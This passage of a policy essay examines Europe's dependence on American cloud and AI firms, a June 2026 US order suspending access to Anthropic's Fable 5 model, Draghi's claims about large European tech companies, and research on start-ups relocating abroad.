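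Bruegel doubts that merging small European providers, as Draghi proposes, would fix this, because a larger company with the same basic products would still have no platform to sell. It recommends following the example of Snowflake and Palantir, American companies that built successful data services on the hyperscalers' infrastructure. Bruegel attributes Draghi's preference for hardware and telecoms to his narrow definition of the digital sector, which covers only 5.5% of EU GDP. That is a little unfair, since the European Commission report discusses the importance of digital technology in every other industry immediately after giving that figure. But Bruegel's criticism of his priorities is still valid, because many of his proposals do concern infrastructure.

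Bruegel's strategy would probably create more successful European companies at a lower cost. They would also run on American infrastructure, which is a disadvantage only if the US might one day restrict access.

### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to AI models, though not to cloud services. The American developer Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. In *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, Martin (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW that Fable 5 was widely available, while Anthropic mostly restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations.

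Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order cited national security and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. The Next Web (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of checking nationality on shared cloud systems.

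Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. European officials discussed access with the White House. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (notice quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reported that the models were available in Europe again the next day.

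The US can therefore cut Europeans off from a leading AI model within hours, and companies from allied countries are not exempt. Before the order, as Martin notes, American export controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

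But the order did not single out Europe, and it is poor evidence that Washington would use AI to put pressure on the EU. It is also little help in estimating how disruptive a long interruption would be. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few companies can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's other models continued to work. Losing a hyperscaler's platform would probably be far more disruptive, because a company can often switch to another AI model more easily than it can rebuild its software.

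The "sovereign cloud" services that Draghi favours would not have helped, because they give European companies no control over an American model. Open models offer better protection, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it after the developer withdraws it. But the company would not get later versions if the developer stopped releasing them or its government blocked their release.

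## Large technology companies and start-ups that move abroad

Europe would depend less on American cloud and AI companies if it had more large technology companies of its own. Draghi writes in Part A of his report for the European Commission that nobody in the EU has built a company worth over EUR 100 billion from scratch in the last fifty years, while all six US companies worth over EUR 1 trillion date from that period. He also argues that Europe loses many of its most promising start-ups before they can grow that large.

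### The EUR 100 billion claim

A footnote defines "from scratch" as starting a new entity, "rather than through mergers, acquisitions or spinoffs from established firms". This definition and the fifty-year limit together exclude most of the obvious counterexamples. The market values in the table are approximate.

| Company | Origin | Value in September 2024 | Does it contradict the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
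| SAP (Germany) | Five former IBM employees, 1972 | Over EUR 200 billion | No, it is two years too old |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Joint venture of Philips and ASM International, 1984 | Over EUR 200 billion | No, it came out of established firms |
| Inditex (Spain) | Clothing workshop, 1963; first Zara shop, 1975; holding company, 1985 | EUR 150 billion | Only if one ignores the workshop |
| Spotify (Sweden) | Two founders in Stockholm, 2006 | EUR 60 billion | No, it was too small |

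So the claim was true when Draghi made it, but only narrowly. If the limit had been fifty-five years, SAP alone would have made it false. Inditex is a doubtful case. Draghi must be counting from 1963, which is reasonable because the 1985 holding company only grouped existing businesses. But Zara is the larger part of Inditex, and anyone who dates the company from the first Zara shop could have disputed the claim in 2024.

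The claim stopped being true in early 2025, about five months after the report came out, when Spotify's market value passed EUR 100 billion. Whether it holds now depends on Spotify's share price. CEPA's *Across the Pond for Profits*, an opinion piece from an American think tank, says Spotify has moved most of its operations to the US. But Spotify's head office is still in Stockholm and its legal seat is in Luxembourg, so it is an EU company even though its shares trade in New York.

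The American half of the comparison is also out of date because Microsoft, founded in 1975, and Apple, founded in 1976, are now both over fifty years old.

Draghi uses a threshold of EUR 100 billion for Europe and EUR 1 trillion for the US, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. A EUR 100 billion threshold for both would have added Oracle, Cisco, Netflix and Tesla, among others, to the American list. The footnote excluding spin-offs is harder to defend. The exclusion makes sense as a way to test whether outsiders can challenge old companies, but it removes ASML, the European technology company that the rest of the world would find hardest to replace. Philips helped to create ASML, so old European companies can evidently produce new leaders too.

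### Four of the top 50

Draghi counts four European companies among the world's top 50 tech companies, based on Companiesmarketcap, a website that ranks companies by market value. Part B of his report lists them with their values on 7 May 2024: ASML ($391 billion), SAP ($222 billion), Siemens ($154 billion) and Schneider Electric ($127 billion). Together they were worth about a tenth as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft combined.

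The number of European tech companies in the top 50 depends on how "tech" and "European" are defined. Siemens makes trains and factory equipment, and Schneider makes electrical equipment, so a strict definition of tech would leave only ASML and SAP. Broader definitions could add Accenture, a consulting company with its legal seat in Dublin, and Arm, a British chip designer. Both were worth roughly USD 100 billion or more at the time and would probably have made the top 50. A fair count could range from two to six, which is low out of 50.

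Draghi's revenue figures are better evidence because they don't depend on share prices or the length of the list. Between 2013 and 2023 the EU's share of global tech revenues fell from 22% to 18%, while the US share rose from 30% to 38%.

Europe also loses companies to foreign buyers. Part B notes that only one EU-based company is a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. This is presumably Booking.com, which started in Amsterdam and has belonged to an American group since 2005. In 19% of online platform acquisitions worldwide, a buyer from outside the EU acquires an EU company, while in only 6% an EU buyer acquires a company outside the EU.

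### Who pays for research

Large companies fund much of the world's research, so a shortage of large tech companies also reduces research spending. Draghi puts the gap in research spending between EU and US companies at EUR 270 billion in 2021. This appears to be the difference in total spending, so part of it reflects the larger American economy. According to Part B, business R&D is about 1.3% of GDP in the EU and 2.4% in the US. EU GDP was a little under EUR 15 trillion in 2021, so matching the American percentage would have taken about EUR 160 billion more. That is still a very large gap, but a more realistic target.

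The gap is widest in digital technology. Among leading software and internet companies, EU firms account for 7% of R&D spending, US firms for 71% and Chinese firms for 15%. In hardware and electronic equipment, the EU share is 12%, compared with 40% for the US and 19% for China.

Fuest and colleagues found that Europe's companies with big research budgets are mostly outside tech, above all in cars. Part B counts 12 European companies among the world's top 50 R&D spenders on one page and 10 EU companies three pages later, perhaps because the first count includes Swiss or British firms. Both counts are well above the four European firms among the top 50 tech companies.

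Rankings of this kind usually credit all of a company's research to the country where it is headquartered. Google's research in Paris therefore counts as American. If a French start-up moves its headquarters to California, its research also counts as American, even if its engineers stay in Paris.

### How many start-ups leave

Draghi's figure of "close to 30%" comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. *In search of EU unicorns* (Testa, Compañó and colleagues, 2022) used data up to mid-2021 from Dealroom, a company database, and found that 40 of 147 EU unicorns, or 27%, had moved their headquarters abroad. Of these, 32 moved to the US, seven to the UK and one to Israel.

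Draghi writes that the 147 unicorns were founded between 2008 and 2021, but those seem to be the years in which they became unicorns. Testa and colleagues found that EU companies took ten years on average to reach a valuation of USD 1 billion, and that 42 had done so by 2017, so many must have been founded before 2008.

*Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*, a summary of research at the Technical University of Munich, reports that start-ups usually move when they are very young. If that is also true of the unicorns, many of the 27% that moved abroad left around 2010 or earlier, when Europe had far less venture capital.

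Mariya Gabriel, then EU innovation commissioner, made a similar point in the foreword to the JRC study. She wrote that "things are starting to change", because the main US funds had opened offices in Europe, mostly in London, and companies no longer had to cross the Atlantic to meet them. US venture capital funds invested about EUR 51 billion in European firms in 2021. Draghi repeated the relocation figure two years after the study came out, without Gabriel's qualification.

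*New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study that the JRC published in April 2026, estimates that 3.3% to 4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital move abroad. The news site Science|Business reports that the study covered almost 17,000 such companies, and that nearly three quarters of those that moved went to the US and 7% to the UK. Only 3% of the movers closed their operations at home. These percentages imply that roughly 560 to 730 companies moved and about 20 left completely.

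Michiel Scheffer, who heads the European Innovation Council, the EU's main funder of innovative start-ups, told Science|Business that there are "a lot of urban legends" about companies leaving. The rate at which start-ups move abroad varies widely between countries, though, from 14.9% in Romania, 8.8% in Bulgaria and 7.7% in Lithuania to 1.9% in Italy and Spain. Start-ups from small countries have to sell abroad early and often have few local investors.

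Estimates for scale-ups fall between those for unicorns and those for start-ups in general. Mind the Bridge's *European dual companies* finds that 14% of European scale-ups move their headquarters abroad while keeping substantial operations, such as research, at home. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) gives a figure of about 10% for EU scale-ups and attributes it to Draghi. But Draghi's main passages on relocation, in chapter 2 of Part A and the innovation chapter of Part B, don't contain this figure, so it deserves less weight than the others until someone identifies its source.

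| Source | Companies | Share that moved | Share of movers that went to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testa and colleagues | 147 EU unicorns | 27% | 80% |
| Mind the Bridge | European scale-ups | 14% | 82% |
| European Investment Bank | EU scale-ups | about 10% | about 85% |
| TUM | European start-ups | 6% | most |
| Domnick and colleagues | European start-ups with venture capital | 3.3% to 4.3% | nearly three quarters |

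### Why the figures differ

These percentages can all be true because the more successful a group of companies is, the larger the share that has moved. Suppose that 680 of 17,000 start-ups (4%) move abroad, and that the 17,000 include all 147 unicorns, 40 of which (27%) are among the movers. Then about 6% of the movers have become unicorns, compared with 0.7% of the companies that stayed. This is only an illustration, since the real studies cover different years and countries.

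The Munich researchers found the same pattern in company values. The 6% of start-ups that moved accounted for 17% of the value that European start-ups created, so the average mover was worth about 3.2 times as much as the average company that stayed. The low JRC rate is therefore less reassuring than it appears, because Europe keeps the great majority of its start-ups but loses the headquarters of a disproportionate number of the valuable ones.

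It is much harder to say whether moving makes companies successful. American investors look for start-ups that already seem promising, and TUM reports that foreign venture capital, particularly from the US, is a strong predictor of relocation. Domnick and colleagues found that only 0.3% to 0.5% of comparable start-ups without venture capital leave. Investors may be persuading companies to move or choosing ones that would have moved anyway.

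Mind the Bridge reports that companies with a headquarters abroad and operations at home raise 30% more capital than those that stay. The same two explanations could account for this difference. A move could also turn a company into a unicorn without improving its business, if American investors will pay more for the same shares.

Studies define relocation differently. The European Investment Bank counts a company as relocated if it sets up its holding company outside the EU, or moves its headquarters or core operations there. Mind the Bridge also includes moves to other European countries, which make up 14% of its cases. A student project for the EIB Institute (2024) found that American companies also move, but mostly within the US. The US therefore keeps most of the companies that move.

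Relocation can explain only part of Europe's shortage of very large technology companies. A company worth USD 1 billion is about a hundredth of the size in Draghi's EUR 100 billion claim, and most unicorns never get close to that size. These studies also leave out people who emigrate before they start a company. CEPA gives the example of Stripe, a payments company founded by two Irish brothers and headquartered in the US. Stripe never moved out of the EU, so the relocation rates would not include it.

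### Why founders move

Gabriel's foreword attributes the unicorns' moves to "access to finance reasons", but founders give a broader explanation. The consultancy EY, working for the European Investment Bank, listed 440 companies that had started in the EU and relocated, mainly to the US. It carried out 91 interviews with founders, executives and others, and kept 71 after checking the data. Interviewees mentioned access to markets and funding most often, followed by simpler regulation, experienced sales staff and stronger support networks. Many said they would have preferred to stay in the EU if it had removed certain barriers.

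EY mainly interviewed companies that had left. Founders who stayed may have faced the same barriers and found ways around them, so the interviews can't show which barriers cause companies to leave. Founders whose companies failed after moving were also probably less likely to take part, which may partly explain why most interviewees considered the move a success.

If start-ups leave mainly to reach customers in a large single market, increasing European venture capital would keep fewer of them in Europe than Gabriel's explanation suggests. This fits Draghi's view that Europe's venture capital industry is small partly because demand is weak.

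But money plays a part in start-ups' moves abroad, especially in their later stages. Part B of Draghi's report states that the US has had 137 venture capital funds larger than USD 1 billion since 2013, while the EU has had 11. Testa and colleagues report that, of the ten venture capital firms that invested most in EU unicorns, three are in Silicon Valley, four in New York and two in London.

### What Europe loses when a headquarters moves

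Science|Business notes that a start-up can move to the US without sending any employees or equipment there. An American fund may agree to invest only if the start-up has a parent company in Delaware, the US state whose company law American investors know best. The founders then register a new company there, and the shareholders exchange their shares in the European company for shares in the new one, which makes the European company a subsidiary.

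Domnick and colleagues found that when companies move abroad, about three quarters of their chief executives move too. But 97% of the companies keep operations in their home country, and all those in the European Investment Bank interviews had kept their research and technical teams in the EU. Europe therefore keeps most of the engineering jobs, at least at first. The larger loss may come later, if a growing company hires its new managers and sales staff near its American headquarters.

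Europe also loses some of the people who could help the next generation of start-ups. Part B explains that business angels, the individuals who invest in very young companies, have often founded or worked at successful start-ups. A founder who gets rich in San Francisco will probably make many of their angel investments there.

The other main loss when companies relocate is control. The European Investment Bank warns that strategic decisions and intellectual property increasingly end up outside Europe. A company with an American parent must also obey American export controls, which can change quickly, as they did with the Fable 5 order in June 2026. This hardly matters for a food delivery app, but for an AI or cybersecurity start-up whose software European governments rely on, it could matter more than the number of jobs that moved.

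These losses are smaller if the company would otherwise have failed, because a company that moves its headquarters abroad can still employ engineers in Europe. Domnick and colleagues argue that moving a headquarters to reach foreign investors can help a company grow, and Science|Business reports their view that some companies would otherwise have gone bankrupt. They suggest asking how many jobs and how much turnover and expertise remain in Europe, which is more useful than counting headquarters but harder to measure. The European Investment Bank says no reliable tool tracks relocation decisions across countries.

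Draghi wants to make it easier for start-ups to stay in Europe by creating an "Innovative European Company", a legal form that would let them operate in every member state without incorporating separately in each. Founders in the interviews asked for a similar "EU Delaware". The EU already has a European company form, the Societas Europaea, but SwissCore's *Why European Startups are scaling abroad* explains that founders can't create one from scratch and that it requires EUR 120,000 in capital. Large companies such as Airbus and SAP use it, but start-ups almost never do.

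A better legal form would make it cheaper to expand inside the EU, and it might persuade some American funds to accept a European parent company. It would be less help to companies that move to be near American customers, or whose investors expect to sell them to an American buyer.
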